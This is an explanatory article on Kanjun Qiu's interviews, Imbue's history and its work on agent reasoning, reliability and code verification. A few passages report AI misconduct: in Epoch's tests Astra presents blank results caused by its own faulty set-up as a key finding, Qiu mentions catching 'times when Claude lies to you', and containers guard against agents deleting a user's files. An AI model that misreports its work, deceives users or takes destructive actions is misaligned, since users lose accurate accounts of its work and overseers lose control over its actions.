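# Kanjun Qiu's interviews and talks on AI agents, personal computing and Imbue

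## Who is Kanjun Qiu, and where have these views been set out?

Kanjun Qiu is an American entrepreneur who runs Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco. She founded it in 2021 with Josh Albrecht, its chief technology officer. Since 2023 she has talked about AI agents on podcasts, in the press and at conferences. An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal, such as editing code or booking a flight, by taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step. Qiu has mostly discussed why agents let their users down, what sort of tool an agent should be, and who should control it.

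### Before Imbue

Qiu took a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at MIT. A September 2023 Forbes profile of Imbue by Konrad and Cai reports that she helped pay her way by writing and running high-frequency trading algorithms. By her own account, working in the High-Low Tech group at MIT's Media Lab influenced her more. In Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered*, a February 2025 episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, she said that the lab gave her a first taste of the "power and magic of computing" and made her want to open computing to more people. *Sew Electric*, an earlier book she co-wrote that uses sewing to teach computer science to school pupils, suggests that this interest is more than a founder's hindsight.

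After MIT, Qiu joined Dropbox, the file-storage company, where she began in business operations and became the first chief of staff to the chief executive, Drew Houston. The company grew from about 300 employees to 1,200 while she was there. She gave new staff a talk on how to be effective, which she thinks about a thousand people heard.

Qiu met Albrecht at a conference in Berkeley in 2014, and he soon persuaded her to leave Dropbox for Ember, his virtual-reality hardware project. They built a headset around a laser projector, but the business never got going. In 2015 they and some friends set up The Archive, a group house in San Francisco where several early OpenAI researchers lived. Qiu and Albrecht talked on and off about starting their own AI laboratory, but it still felt "a little too crazy", she told Konrad and Cai. The pair chose a more practical project, applying machine learning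 to recruiting.

That company, Sourceress, went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2017 and raised $3.5 million in seed money. Its software searched for people who might suit a job, including people who were not looking for one, and helped the employer write to them. Qiu described how it worked in Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, a podcast interview from October 2023. Language models could not yet write a convincing personal email, so Sourceress employed a team of human writers and automated as much of their work as it could. Interested candidates then appeared in the hiring manager's inbox.

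One of the two lessons Qiu took from Sourceress was commercial. A client who fills a job stops needing a recruiter, so the better the service works, the sooner the client leaves. Qiu gave the example of a business that loses 30% of its revenue each year. It must win $300,000 of new business to keep sales level at $1 million, and $3 million to keep them level at $10 million, so growth slows as the company gets bigger. Sourceress reached millions in sales and then stalled. In late 2020 the founders closed it and returned about $4 million to investors. Josh Stein of the venture firm Threshold, which had backed Sourceress, told Konrad and Cai that there was "nothing wrong with Sourceress per se", only that it would not be a breakout success.

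The lesson about trust matters more for what followed. A hiring manager cannot see how a piece of software chose a candidate. Qiu said clients had to be able to believe that Sourceress had vetted the candidates properly and picked each one for a reason. She thinks this problem is worse with an agent that works alone for a long time, because the user has to wonder whether it "actually" thought the situation through. She told Latent Space that the product "worked quite well", but that the company "never really fully got there" in making something people could rely on. The second remark is more useful because a founder has little to gain from making it. Sourceress is also a slightly odd precedent for autonomous software, because people handled so many of its emails.

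### From Generally Intelligent to Imbue

Qiu dates the idea for the next company to late 2019 and early 2020, when self-supervised learning had begun to work on images as well as text. Self-supervised learning trains a model on data that nobody has labeled. With text, developers typically hide the next word and train the model to predict it. With images, one method is to train the model to match two altered copies of the same picture. Developers call this pre-training when they do it with a very large amount of data, and it is the first and largest stage in making a modern AI model. The result is a foundation model, a large model with broad knowledge on which people can build many applications.

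Qiu reasoned that people also learn mostly without a teacher, by looking things up and working them out, so a machine that could do the same might take on much bigger jobs than computers had before. The comparison is loose, because a person looks things up for a purpose and a model filling gaps in text doesn't have one, but scale was a good bet in 2020.

In *Generally Intelligent #0*, Albrecht and Qiu (2020) launched a podcast that December for deep-learning researchers, to share the hunches and lessons from failure that usually stayed in private conversation. The company, also called Generally Intelligent, followed in 2021 and introduced itself to the public in October 2022. Its launch post described a laboratory that wanted a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which it considered critical to making AI safe. With the post, the company released Avalon, a research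 environment made of simulated worlds for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Within a year the founders had moved away from pure reinforcement learning and towards language models that could reason.

The company raised money in two main rounds. In 2022 it raised a $20 million Series A, in which the largest investor was Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been a regular guest at The Archive. On 7 September 2023 it announced its new name and a $200 million Series B at a valuation of over $1 billion. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company's law firm in the deal, Imbue chose the name to reflect its focus on "imbuing computers with intelligence and human values". McCaleb's non-profit, the Astera Institute, led the round, and NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use,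 also invested. Imbue later raised another $12 million from Amazon's Alexa Fund and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The three sums total $232 million, which is presumably the "$230M" in Qiu's conference biographies.

Some podcast pages get these dates wrong. Masters of Scale puts the billion-dollar valuation in 2022, but it dates from September 2023. Its short biography, *Kanjun Qiu*, gives 2022 as the year Imbue launched. The public launch and the Series A did happen that year, so the mistake about the valuation is understandable.

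Imbue was small for its valuation. Konrad and Cai found that it had about 20 employees, access to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and no public agent. Qiu's stated ambition was to do for AI agents what Xerox PARC, the research centre that made computers usable by non-specialists in the 1970s, had done for the personal computer. Several well-known investors, speaking anonymously, doubted that the team had the credentials to run a serious AI laboratory. One who knew the founders attributed such doubts to venture capitalists' habit of backing people from the same few prestigious places, but still wondered how Imbue would differ from better-funded rivals. McCaleb said that a private demonstration had convinced him, but nobody outside could check it. Albrecht would say only that a mainstream product was more than months and probably less than a decade away.

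### Human agency

Qiu was talking about agency in the older sense of people's power to shape their own lives long before she had an AI agent to show. Her interview on Minus One, a podcast about what people do before they know what they will build, is the fullest account of her life. Imbue's *Agency in the age of AI* (2024) summarises it as the story of her path from Dropbox to founding companies, and draws out two of her beliefs. She thinks that play is a key part of agency in both people and AI systems, and that the community around a person strongly influences what they go on to attempt. The second belief fits her own experience, as she started a group house and met her largest backer through that circle.

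Other interviews confirm that Qiu's interest in agency is an old one. When Latent Space asked what people would not learn from her LinkedIn profile, she said her friends would call her "obsessed with agency". A host objected that this was work, but she disagreed and described long conversations with friends about what was blocking them. She says she runs the company in the same spirit. Most companies proudly call their employees assets, she said, but an owner can discard an asset at any time. She would rather treat employees as "creative agents" and build jobs around what gives each of them energy. On her personal website, Qiu writes that everything she does "centers around human agency and potential".

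Qiu explains the link to computers by analogy with housework. She told Latent Space that if she had been born a woman in 1900, she would have spent most of her time carrying water, fetching wood and scrubbing dishes. Cheap energy made possible the stove, the dishwasher and running water, which freed up that time for people like her. She thinks "intellectual energy" is now at the stage physical energy was at then. Computers still need constant supervision, so people sit at screens all day. A machine that could be trusted to pay the bills and plan the trip would free its owner for work that only people can do, or that they enjoy.

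This attractive picture leaves out an agent's continuing connection to the company whose computers it runs on. A dishwasher does the same job whoever made it, and has no further connection to its manufacturer once it is in the kitchen. Qiu emphasized this difference in later interviews. By August 2024 she already had a test for empowerment. In Imbue's *Reinventing AI agents* (2024), an extract from the podcast Gradient Dissent, she says it means that people feel "I know how to customize this to my needs". Wright put the two senses of "agency" side by side in the title of an episode of his podcast Nonzero, *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI*.

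### The interviews and their limits

In nearly all of this material, Qiu is a chief executive talking about her own field, and often about her own product. She also has money in other AI start-ups through Outset Capital, a small fund that she and Albrecht set up. She often explains her reasons in detail. Her interviews are good evidence of what she believed on a given date, or wanted customers and recruits to believe, but poor evidence that Imbue's tools worked.

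The hosts seldom pressed her. NVIDIA, which invested in Imbue and makes its chips, hosted her twice. NVIDIA's *AI's New Frontier* reports a conversation at the company's GTC conference in March 2024 in which Qiu and an NVIDIA vice president "often completed each other's sentences". She was a guest on NVIDIA's podcast that December, and Kravitz wrote up the episode for the company's blog in *Imbue's Kanjun Qiu Shares Insights on How to Build Smarter AI Agents*. Minus One comes from South Park Commons, a community of founders that Qiu used to belong to. One of Latent Space's two hosts was a partner at a venture firm. Investors also host No Priors, where she and Albrecht appeared in *AI Agents That Reason and Code* (2023). Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Pioneers of AI and also an investor, told Qiu more than once that she loved her ideas. Qiu still answered frankly when el Kaliouby asked whether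 a user could simply tell an Imbue agent to build a health app from wearable-sensor data. She replied that this would be "awesome and magical, but would not work".

Journalists provide some balance. Konrad and Cai sought out skeptics and found them, though Threshold, by then an Imbue shareholder, now carries their article on its website. VentureBeat interviewed both founders in the week of the funding news and asked about OpenAI, which they did not see as a direct competitor. According to the transcript that Imbue reposted, the podcast Decoder invited Qiu as a "close watcher of the industry" to discuss the week's AI news, so she had less occasion to promote a product.

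By 2026 a good part of the record came from Imbue itself. In its newsletter, Imbue published Qiu's opening remarks from The Art of Being Human, its series of evening events. Imbue's *Pope Leo's Encyclical* advertises a later evening in the series, on the Pope's letter about AI. The company also revived its podcast with *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, in which Qiu talks to Imbue's head of policy, Matt Boulos, about who will hold power in an age of intelligent machines. Outside the company, HumanX's *Kanjun Qiu* records a panel and a question session at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, and Play Podcasts lists an interview on Possible, the show LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger. PrometheusRoot's *Kanjun Qiu*, an unofficial list of her appearances, includes one on The MAD Podcast but gives only the year.

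| Date | Programme or outlet | Host or setting | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The MAD Podcast | Matt Turck | AI agents that can reason |
| 2023 | Ben Yeoh Chats | Ben Yeoh | AI, the study of science, creativity and dance |
| September 2023 | Forbes | Konrad and Cai | The founders' history, the Series B and its doubters |
| September 2023 | VentureBeat | Press interview with both founders | Imbue's place beside OpenAI and others |
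| 14 October 2023 | Latent Space | Alessio Fanelli and Swyx | Why agents do not yet work |
| 16 November 2023 | No Priors | Sarah Guo and Elad Gil | Reasoning, and general against specialised agents |
| 20 March 2024 | NVIDIA GTC conference | Bryan Catanzaro | Why delegation is hard; agents as a layer between person and computer |
| 8 August 2024 | Gradient Dissent | Lukas Biewald | Agents that write and check code |
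| August 2024 | Minus One | Aditya Agarwal | Human agency, play and community |
| December 2024 | NVIDIA AI Podcast | Noah Kravitz | Agents and the personal computer; checking AI output |
| January 2025 | Nonzero | Robert Wright | Human agency and "agentic" AI |
| 5 February 2025 | Pioneers of AI | Rana el Kaliouby | Letting people make their own software |
| 9 October 2025 | Decoder | News discussion | The week's AI stories and their social effects |
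| 2026 | HumanX | Panel with Replit and Fireworks AI; separate Q&A | Who builds software now |
| 11 April 2026 (published) | The Art of Being Human | Imbue's own event | Opening remarks on human questions in a technological age |
| 3 June 2026 | Possible | Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger | What it takes to trust AI |
| Mid-2026 | The Art of Being Human | Imbue's own event, with Matt Boulos and Ashley Zhang | Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI |

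The exact wording of the transcripts also needs some care. Masters of Scale warns that software produces its transcripts and that nobody fully corrects them. Latent Space's transcript spells Sourceress as "Sorceress", and SimCLR, an image-learning method that Qiu credits with changing her mind about AI, as "SimClear". Factual errors slip through too. A Latent Space host said that Sourceress had raised $30 million, and Qiu didn't correct him or her. Konrad and Cai mention only the $3.5 million seed round, and Qiu refers to a later Series A without giving its size. Imbue's own pages can also contain errors. *Human agency vs. “agentic” AI* (2025) announces the conversation with Robert Wright, but its description names Rana el Kaliouby as the host.

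## Why did Qiu say that reasoning was holding agents back?

In autumn 2023, Qiu told VentureBeat that "reasoning is the core blocker to agents that work really well". A month later she gave the full argument on Latent Space, where she talked as much about reliability as about reasoning.

### What Qiu meant by reasoning

Her main example was writing an essay. A person writes a draft, reads it back, sees that one part is thin and does more research. The research upsets the outline, so the writer rearranges it and rewrites. The purpose of the essay may change too. A language model in 2023 typically wrote from the first word to the last without revising.

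An agent booking a flight has to decide when to ask the user questions, because asking about every detail saves no time and never asking may lead it to buy the wrong ticket. Qiu wanted an agent to judge how certain it was about the flight and how serious a mistake would be, and to ask when the risk was high. She included all of this in "reasoning", along with playing out scenarios and making and changing plans. In its funding announcement, Imbue also included gathering new information and discarding hypotheses.

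This definition is very broad, and much of it is closer to what most people would call judgment. The breadth makes Qiu's claim plausible but also hard to disprove, because almost anything an agent does wrong can count as a failure to reason.

Qiu thought models were weak at reasoning because the internet contains surprisingly little explicit reasoning. That seems right, since people publish the finished essay and throw away the drafts, so web pages contain many conclusions but little of the work that led to them.

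### What Imbue learned from Avalon

Imbue had first tried a different approach with Avalon, a set of simulated worlds that eight engineers built in six to eight weeks. It ran on an open-source game engine that was about a hundred times faster than Minecraft. The team wanted to find out how one agent could learn many different tasks without a researcher designing a separate reward for each, so Avalon used the same reward for every task.

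The researchers could also make each level easier or harder, which mattered more than they had expected. Qiu said that the learning algorithms did not work at all without a curriculum, a series of levels that starts easy and gets harder. She explained that easy levels give the agent more signal. An agent that starts with more or less random movements will almost never finish a hard level, so it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from, but it sometimes finishes an easy level by chance.

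With a curriculum, the agents learned to climb hand over hand and to open doors that needed several switches and a lever. They could not do anything higher-level, and they were unreliable even at these tasks. Qiu concluded that "pure reinforcement learning is not a good vehicle for planning and reasoning".

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had already taught itself superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning in 2017, though its designers gave it the exact rules of each game and a procedure for searching through future moves, neither of which an Avalon agent had. Avalon better supports the narrower claim that an agent with no knowledge of the world and no built-in way to look ahead will struggle to learn to plan from rewards alone.

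Imbue turned to language partly because of SayCan, a robotics project in which a language model worked out in words what a robot should do next. Qiu's friend Chelsea Finn, a Stanford researcher, had worked on it. When a Latent Space host asked whether the words mattered more to the agent or to the person watching it, Qiu said the person. She thought fairly general agents without readable reasoning would probably be possible, but she didn't want them. Imbue had an agent that wrote software tests and "goes off rails all the time", and she wanted to be able to see why it had written a particular test. Her objection to pure reinforcement learning was partly about what it could achieve, but she also thought it produced agents that people could neither inspect nor correct. She did not discuss whether a model's written steps always match the process that produced its answer. If they don't, they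 are much less useful for finding a fault.

### Writing down how to reason

If the internet held too little reasoning, Imbue would have to make its own. Qiu said that people reason better than they did 3,000 years ago because they have invented strategies for it. One is "noticing you're confused", which she dated to the rise of science in the 1600s. A person who notices this should ask what the original claim was, what the evidence for it is, whether that evidence supports it, and whether the claim is correct.

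Suppose an agent finds a $90 fare for Friday when every other fare is around $400. The gap should prompt the agent to check the fare, since its only evidence is a single listing. When it checks, it finds that the listing is for a Friday next month, so it goes on searching. Imbue generated written examples of reasoning and used them to pre-train its models. A model trained on thousands of passages in which someone notices an odd result and checks it is more likely to write out a similar check when it gets an odd result.

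One attraction of generated data was its lower cost. Swyx, one of the hosts, cited estimates that Meta had spent $3 million to $4 million on computing for its Llama 2 model and perhaps $20 million to $25 million on labeled data. Qiu said that generated data was nearly as good as data labeled by people. Swyx was uneasy because a model that learns from another model's writing is resampling patterns that already differ from the way people write, and he said the differences could build up.

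Qiu replied that she wanted a different mix. The internet is a skewed sample of human thought anyway, and Imbue was deliberately making one part of the mix "really spiky", so that careful reasoning appeared far more often than it does online. This is a fair answer to the worry that generated text does not resemble human text, but it leaves open whether the generated reasoning is any good, since a model can learn bad arguments from its own output as easily as sound ones.

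Qiu called code the most explicit example of reasoning on the internet, because a program states what each variable means and then uses it, while ordinary prose leaves the reader to work out much of its structure. Imbue also reported that models trained without code reasoned poorly, a result it found surprising and could explain only tentatively. Code also let the company measure whether a change to a model had improved it, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

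The hosts also brought up George Hotz, the programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. By their account, he thought that people were not all that complicated and that a model with enough computing power would eventually learn on its own why they make the decisions they do. Qiu disagreed, saying that Imbue had definite ideas about good reasoning and would teach it directly rather than wait for it to emerge from "this black box".

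### Reliability and leaky abstractions

Good reasoning alone would not have been enough. Qiu said that "maybe 50% plus of the work" was getting dependable behaviour from a system that is partly random, where a small change in the wording of a request can change the result. A month after Imbue raised $200 million to build agents, the hosts asked her which of its own was the most successful, and she answered, "The agents don't work." The exceptions did tiny jobs such as changing the colour of a button on a website.

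She described the problem as a "leaky abstraction". In software, an abstraction is a simplified layer that lets people ignore what lies beneath it. Someone who adds two numbers in a spreadsheet doesn't have to think about transistors, because the transistors practically never get the sum wrong. An abstraction leaks when faults in the lower layers affect the person using it. Text from a language model is leaky in this way, so a developer cannot treat one step of an agent's work as finished and build the next on it.

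If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Qiu made a similar point using the mechanical computers of the 1930s, in which small errors compounded during a calculation. Digital circuits can correct small errors along the way, and she wanted something comparable for agents.

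She also compared agents to self-driving cars, where developers got 80% of the way and then found the remaining 20% very hard. She said a car is the harder case because it moves at 70 miles an hour, but an agent that works half the time is still "really annoying".

Developers already had many partial remedies, such as having models criticise one another, letting them look up documents, or spending more computing power on each answer. The hosts mentioned MetaGPT, a system in which copies of a model play different roles in a software team. Qiu thought that combining enough of these techniques might well produce high reliability, but that the instructions to the model were getting messy and developers needed something cleaner. She named a lack of memory as another obstacle to very long tasks. A scientist accumulates countless small observations over a career, and she did not think that looking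 things up in documents could replace them.

A month later, on No Priors, the founders described progress as gradual. The episode's show notes open with the prediction that the future of technology is "25-person companies powered by AI agents", which was close to Imbue's size at the time. An extract in Imbue's *Developing agents that can reason and code* describes one range from specialised agents to general ones, and another from "copilots", which work with a person, to agents that act alone. In this account, better reasoning would move agents along both ranges, and no single technology was missing. This is more cautious than the talk of a "core blocker", and it better fits what happened later.

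### The model Imbue trained

In 2023, Imbue planned to pre-train its own models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a cluster of about 10,000 H100 chips. The model it reported on in June 2024 had 70 billion parameters. According to Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch*, about a dozen engineers and researchers trained it on 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

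Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes a cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 computers. About a tenth of the machines would not start at first, and the wiring plan had accidentally produced eight separate networks instead of one. In Latent Space's *State of the Art* (2024), Albrecht explained that Imbue had helped its supplier, Voltage Park, set up several clusters, which also had to suit other customers. The smaller figure therefore does not prove that Imbue had cut back its plans.

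After further training on multiple-choice reasoning tests, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on them and came close to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had been trained on more than seven times as much data. The result against Llama is impressive for such a small team. The win over GPT-4o means less, because Imbue had tuned its own model on those tests and OpenAI had not. Imbue acknowledged this and said GPT-4o would have done better if it had been allowed to write out its reasoning first, which neither model was. The comparison also tested little of what Qiu had meant by reasoning, because answering a multiple-choice question without showing any working doesn't involve redrafting, asking the user questions or changing plans.

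Imbue published its tools and test data but did not release the model. Jonathan Frankle of the data company Databricks, who appeared on the podcast with Albrecht, said there were "plenty of weights out there", meaning finished models that anyone could download. Their availability weakened the case for a small company to train its own from scratch. By December 2024, Kravitz reported, Imbue was focusing on post-training and fine-tuning, the later and cheaper stages that adapt an existing model.

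Imbue later gave up on supplying the reasoning itself but kept working on reliability. Its blog lists no further reports of a large model up to May 2026, and several posts from that spring are about running hundreds of agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model. In 2023 the company had said it did not intend to turn its coding agents into a product. In autumn 2025 it released Sculptor, which Albrecht, writing for Imbue the following January, called the first product it had shipped. AI Engineer's *Beyond the Prototype* describes Sculptor as a workspace for coding agents. Another Imbue tool, Vet, catches the agents' mistakes.

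### How reasoning models arrived

Other companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its method. The developer starts with a pre-trained language model and gives it a problem whose answer a computer can check. The model writes many attempts, a grader marks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. After many rounds the model writes longer solutions, tries alternatives and goes back over its mistakes.

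Qiu had been talking about *pure* reinforcement learning, so this only appears to refute what she said. An Avalon agent started with no knowledge. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, so it gets some of the problems right from the beginning and the grader has something to reward. Imbue had learned the same lesson about signal from its curriculum. The new models also reason in language, as Qiu wanted. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

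She was further off about where the strategies would come from. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples, and it still learned to stop and recheck its steps, so nobody had to write thousands of passages about noticing confusion. DeepSeek did add some worked examples for the main version of R1, largely because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Pre-training didn't need a large share of generated reasoning either. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text and code, fifteen times as much data as Imbue had used.

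Hotz's prediction looks better than it did in 2023, although computing power was not enough on its own. SemiAnalysis notes that most of the tasks for this kind of training must be built from scratch, which takes a lot of labour. Developers began with mathematics because it is easy to grade, and have since moved into areas such as healthcare and financial modelling. People now work on setting problems and checking answers, whereas Imbue had planned to write out the thinking. Grading also addresses much of Swyx's worry about generated data, because although a reasoning model learns from its own writing, an outside check determines which parts are reinforced.

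### What agents could do by late 2026

Agents can now do far more than the button-changing agents of 2023. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it completes 72.6% of tasks, taking about 40 minutes each. Latent Space, which titled its interview with Qiu *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, tried Astra on every practical task its team could think of and called it one of the first models to be "fully capable AI Engineers".

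Astra also scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. If reasoning in the narrow sense had been the only obstacle, such a model should be able to take over much office work. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers would have rejected the two models' work on every task or sent it back for revision.

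Some of the failures resemble Qiu's examples. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. A person who noticed their own confusion would have checked the set-up, but Astra reported the blank results as a key finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. In research tasks they tended to rely on their first attempts, which is roughly the fault Qiu had illustrated with the essay.

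Agents do even worse on longer projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

Reasoning in Qiu's wide sense therefore still holds agents back, though on much harder work than in 2023. Agents do best on clearly defined tasks, as in coding and data analysis, and Hong and colleagues have already had to drop one such task from their test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

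## What would it mean for a computer to work for its user?

In 2023, Qiu hoped for a computer that would pay her bills and plan her travel for her. Agents in late 2026 can do a fair amount of that work, but she had turned away from the idea well before they could. By early 2025 she was arguing that people should instead want the power to change what their computers do.

### From assistant to programming language

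In her Pioneers of AI interview for Masters of Scale, Qiu said that Imbue had also started out thinking of an agent as a personal assistant. One of the two things that changed her mind was the difficulty of delegating. A founder has to work out what to hand over and how, and so does a person using a general agent. People found such agents difficult to use because they didn't know what the agents were good at and couldn't tell what to trust them with. A narrow tool such as a calculator avoids this problem because people know what it can do.

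Her other reason was about what sort of future is worth having. In one popular story, a brilliant AI system guides a person through building a nuclear reactor, telling them which materials to fetch and how to put them together. Qiu wants to "topple that story" because the machine makes the decisions. She said an assistant is "somebody else's thing", whereas people feel power over their homes because they can bring in whatever they like and rebuild the rooms.

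Qiu instead starts from the agent's position between a person and a computer. The agent communicates with the person through language or some other interface, and it instructs the computer. The most general way to instruct a computer is to write code, and even a customer-service bot depends on code that somebody wrote. An agent that can write any code its user needs can therefore get the computer to do anything the computer is capable of. In this sense, Qiu said, an agent is "essentially a higher level programming language".

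She had made part of this argument in October 2023, when she told Latent Space that agents were a kind of "natural language programming language" and that Imbue's interfaces were like the editors in which programmers write and test code. She called chat a primitive way of dealing with an agent and, borrowing a point from the designer Linus Lee, compared it to the ruled lines that early word processors showed because people were used to notepads. She wanted users to be able to fork an agent, copying it partway through a task so that each copy could try something different. The interview includes both the idea of a computer that runs errands and the idea of one that anyone can program. By 2025 she was arguing against the first idea and for the second.

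The comparison with a programming language holds better for convenience than for precision. El Kaliouby, the host of Pioneers of AI, remembered hating assembly language, in which a programmer spells out the processor's individual steps, and then moving up to Pascal, C and Python. Each let her write less, but a request in English is often ambiguous in a way that a Python program isn't. "Show me how I slept" could mean hours in bed, hours asleep or a score out of a hundred, and the agent has to guess. The new definition also doesn't entirely solve the delegation problem, because people may have just as little idea what to ask of a tool that can write any program.

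### Building a health app

El Kaliouby hoped an Imbue agent could give her a health app that combined her sensor data with her medical records and latest blood tests, and then recommended food and exercise. Qiu thought that simply asking for the app "would not work" because writing the code is only part of making software.

Somebody also has to design the data model, which sets out what the app stores and how the pieces relate. Suppose a ring records a night's sleep under the day it began and a watch records it under the day it ended. An app that combines their data without correcting for the difference will count some nights twice and miss others. Programmers also have to manage changes, which they do by saving a working version, adding something, testing it, and going back to the saved version if the addition was a mistake.

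Imbue was therefore building a tool that built apps one feature at a time. El Kaliouby would first import the data from her ring, look at it and save that version. Then she would connect her medical records. If the second step went wrong, she would know roughly where the fault was and could undo that step alone. If an agent had built the whole app at once, she would have to find the fault among dozens of decisions she never knew it had made. Qiu said this finer control gave people trust. She said she had tried all the app builders, and the result was never quite what she wanted, even when she interrupted them halfway.

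Agents have since become much better programmers, and a current one could probably make a working version of this app from a single request. That weakens Qiu's claim that this "would not work", but not her reasons for going in steps. El Kaliouby had not yet decided how her app should handle conflicts between two devices. Even a better model would have to get her decision or make the choice for her, which she might not notice.

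Qiu also thought that programmers' habits for working together, such as writing a specification, saving versions and testing, should be part of the new "language". Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, made a similar argument in Imbue's *Malleable software and human agency*, a podcast recorded after the launch of Sculptor. He sees collaboration between people and AI as mostly a problem of version control, the system programmers use to track and combine changes. He thinks coding took off as a use for AI partly because programmers already had a good routine for reviewing a proposed change before accepting it, while most other office work has no routine as good.

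### Changing software at the point of use

By October 2025, Qiu was talking less about making new apps and more about altering existing ones. In Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025), a transcript of her interview on Decoder, she gives the example of a doctor who has to fill in many fields in a medical records system that doesn't suit the work. Qiu wants the doctor to be able to tell an agent what is wrong and change the system on the spot, which she calls "modifying at the point of use". She reasons that doctors know what they need, and that software has been hard to change mainly because developers are expensive.

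Litt's experience suggests the demand is real. He once worked for a company that supplied software to thousands of schools, and its designers tried to produce one report that suited them all. Teachers and principals kept telling him they exported the data and used Excel instead. Their spreadsheets were ugly and buggy, but did exactly what they wanted. Sometimes the only change was to a colour that made the children feel bad. Litt pointed out that opening a spreadsheet also opens the tool for editing it, which is not true of most apps.

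Litt also gave reasons why making code easier to produce will not be enough. People who make software need a way to get paid, and app stores assume that users never edit the code. He also found that when he wanted to change a tool, he usually had only five minutes to do it. At the research laboratory Ink & Switch, he worked on Patchwork, an environment in which people could edit their tools while using them, much as they would edit a shared document. A colleague's half-finished change could break the tool for everyone, so the team had to add version control that non-programmers could use.

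The doctor's case is harder than the teacher's spreadsheet because other people rely on the record. Hiding a useless field on one doctor's screen does little harm, but deleting it from the record could remove something a pharmacist checks or the billing office needs. A safe system would have to let doctors change their own view freely while protecting the shared data. Litt favours explicit limits of this kind and thinks they make people bolder. He gave the example of HyperCard, a 1980s Apple program that let beginners draw and write at the lower levels and kept programming for the highest.

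### Verification and the feel of clay

A person who changes software without reading the code needs another reason to believe that it works. Qiu was interested in this problem before she talked about doctors. According to Imbue, her August 2024 conversation on Gradient Dissent covered AI systems that verify code as well as write it. Kravitz reports that on the NVIDIA podcast that December, Qiu described post-training intended to improve verification. She also argued there that a good way of working with agents would have to be invented.

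On Pioneers of AI, Qiu explained why verification mattered so much to her. Software engineers trust code after reading or testing it, but reading a language model's code is "very arduous", and better models produce more of it. Imbue therefore looked for ways to check the code without making the user read it. Albrecht made the same case to programmers in his 2025 talk for AI Engineer, arguing that a team needs evidence of how an agent's code behaves before shipping it.

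The usual evidence is a test, which runs the code on a case where the right answer is known. A test for the health app might enter sleep from 11 p.m. Monday to 7 a.m. Tuesday and check that the app counts the eight hours only once. The programmer Simon Willison said in March 2026 that agents are far more likely to produce working code if they write the test before the code. He had always found that method tedious, but he doesn't mind an agent spending a few minutes on it. He also sees people using coding agents without any tests, which he calls "a terrible idea".

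Tests are less useful when the user doesn't know the right answer. El Kaliouby can say how long she slept, but most people couldn't say what diet should follow from a blood test. An agent that misunderstands a request may also put the same misunderstanding into both the test and the code, and the code will pass. With verification, users have to say precisely what the code should do instead of reading it. Non-programmers have a better chance of doing that, but it still takes work.

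Trust also affected the interface. Qiu said "autonomy is not the goal", and that Imbue was trying to move away from delegation and make its tools "tactile", so the user could mould the work like clay. Users have few ways to control an autonomous agent while it runs. Qiu was also excited by voice, and by the researcher Bret Victor's experiments in computing with physical objects around a room.

This approach is open to Qiu's own 2023 complaint that computers need constant supervision. An interface that depends on a person's touch does no work while that person is away, so the more it depends on them, the less time it saves them.

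### Sculptor

Imbue applied these ideas in Sculptor, a desktop app for running several coding agents at once, which it launched on 30 September 2025. Early on, the company marketed it with the slogan *The missing UI for Claude Code*, referring to Anthropic's coding agent. The user was meant to be the architect while agents handled the details.

Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off environment with a separate copy of the project, where it could run programs and tests without asking permission each time. Albrecht, writing as thejash in *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News, said one reason for using containers was that an unconfined agent might delete the user's home directory. A feature called Pairing Mode copied changes both ways between the agent and the user's own editor, so that both could work on the same code. The user then merged the changes worth keeping and discarded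 the rest.

Another feature, Suggestions, used language models and ordinary testing tools to look for faults in the agents' work. Qiu told the forum that it caught bugs and "times when Claude lies to you". She said Imbue's plans differed from those of a rival, Conductor, because Imbue was concentrating on verification, so that people could trust the code more and work at a higher level. Imbue switched Suggestions on for everyone that December, though users who wanted less noise or lower bills could turn it off.

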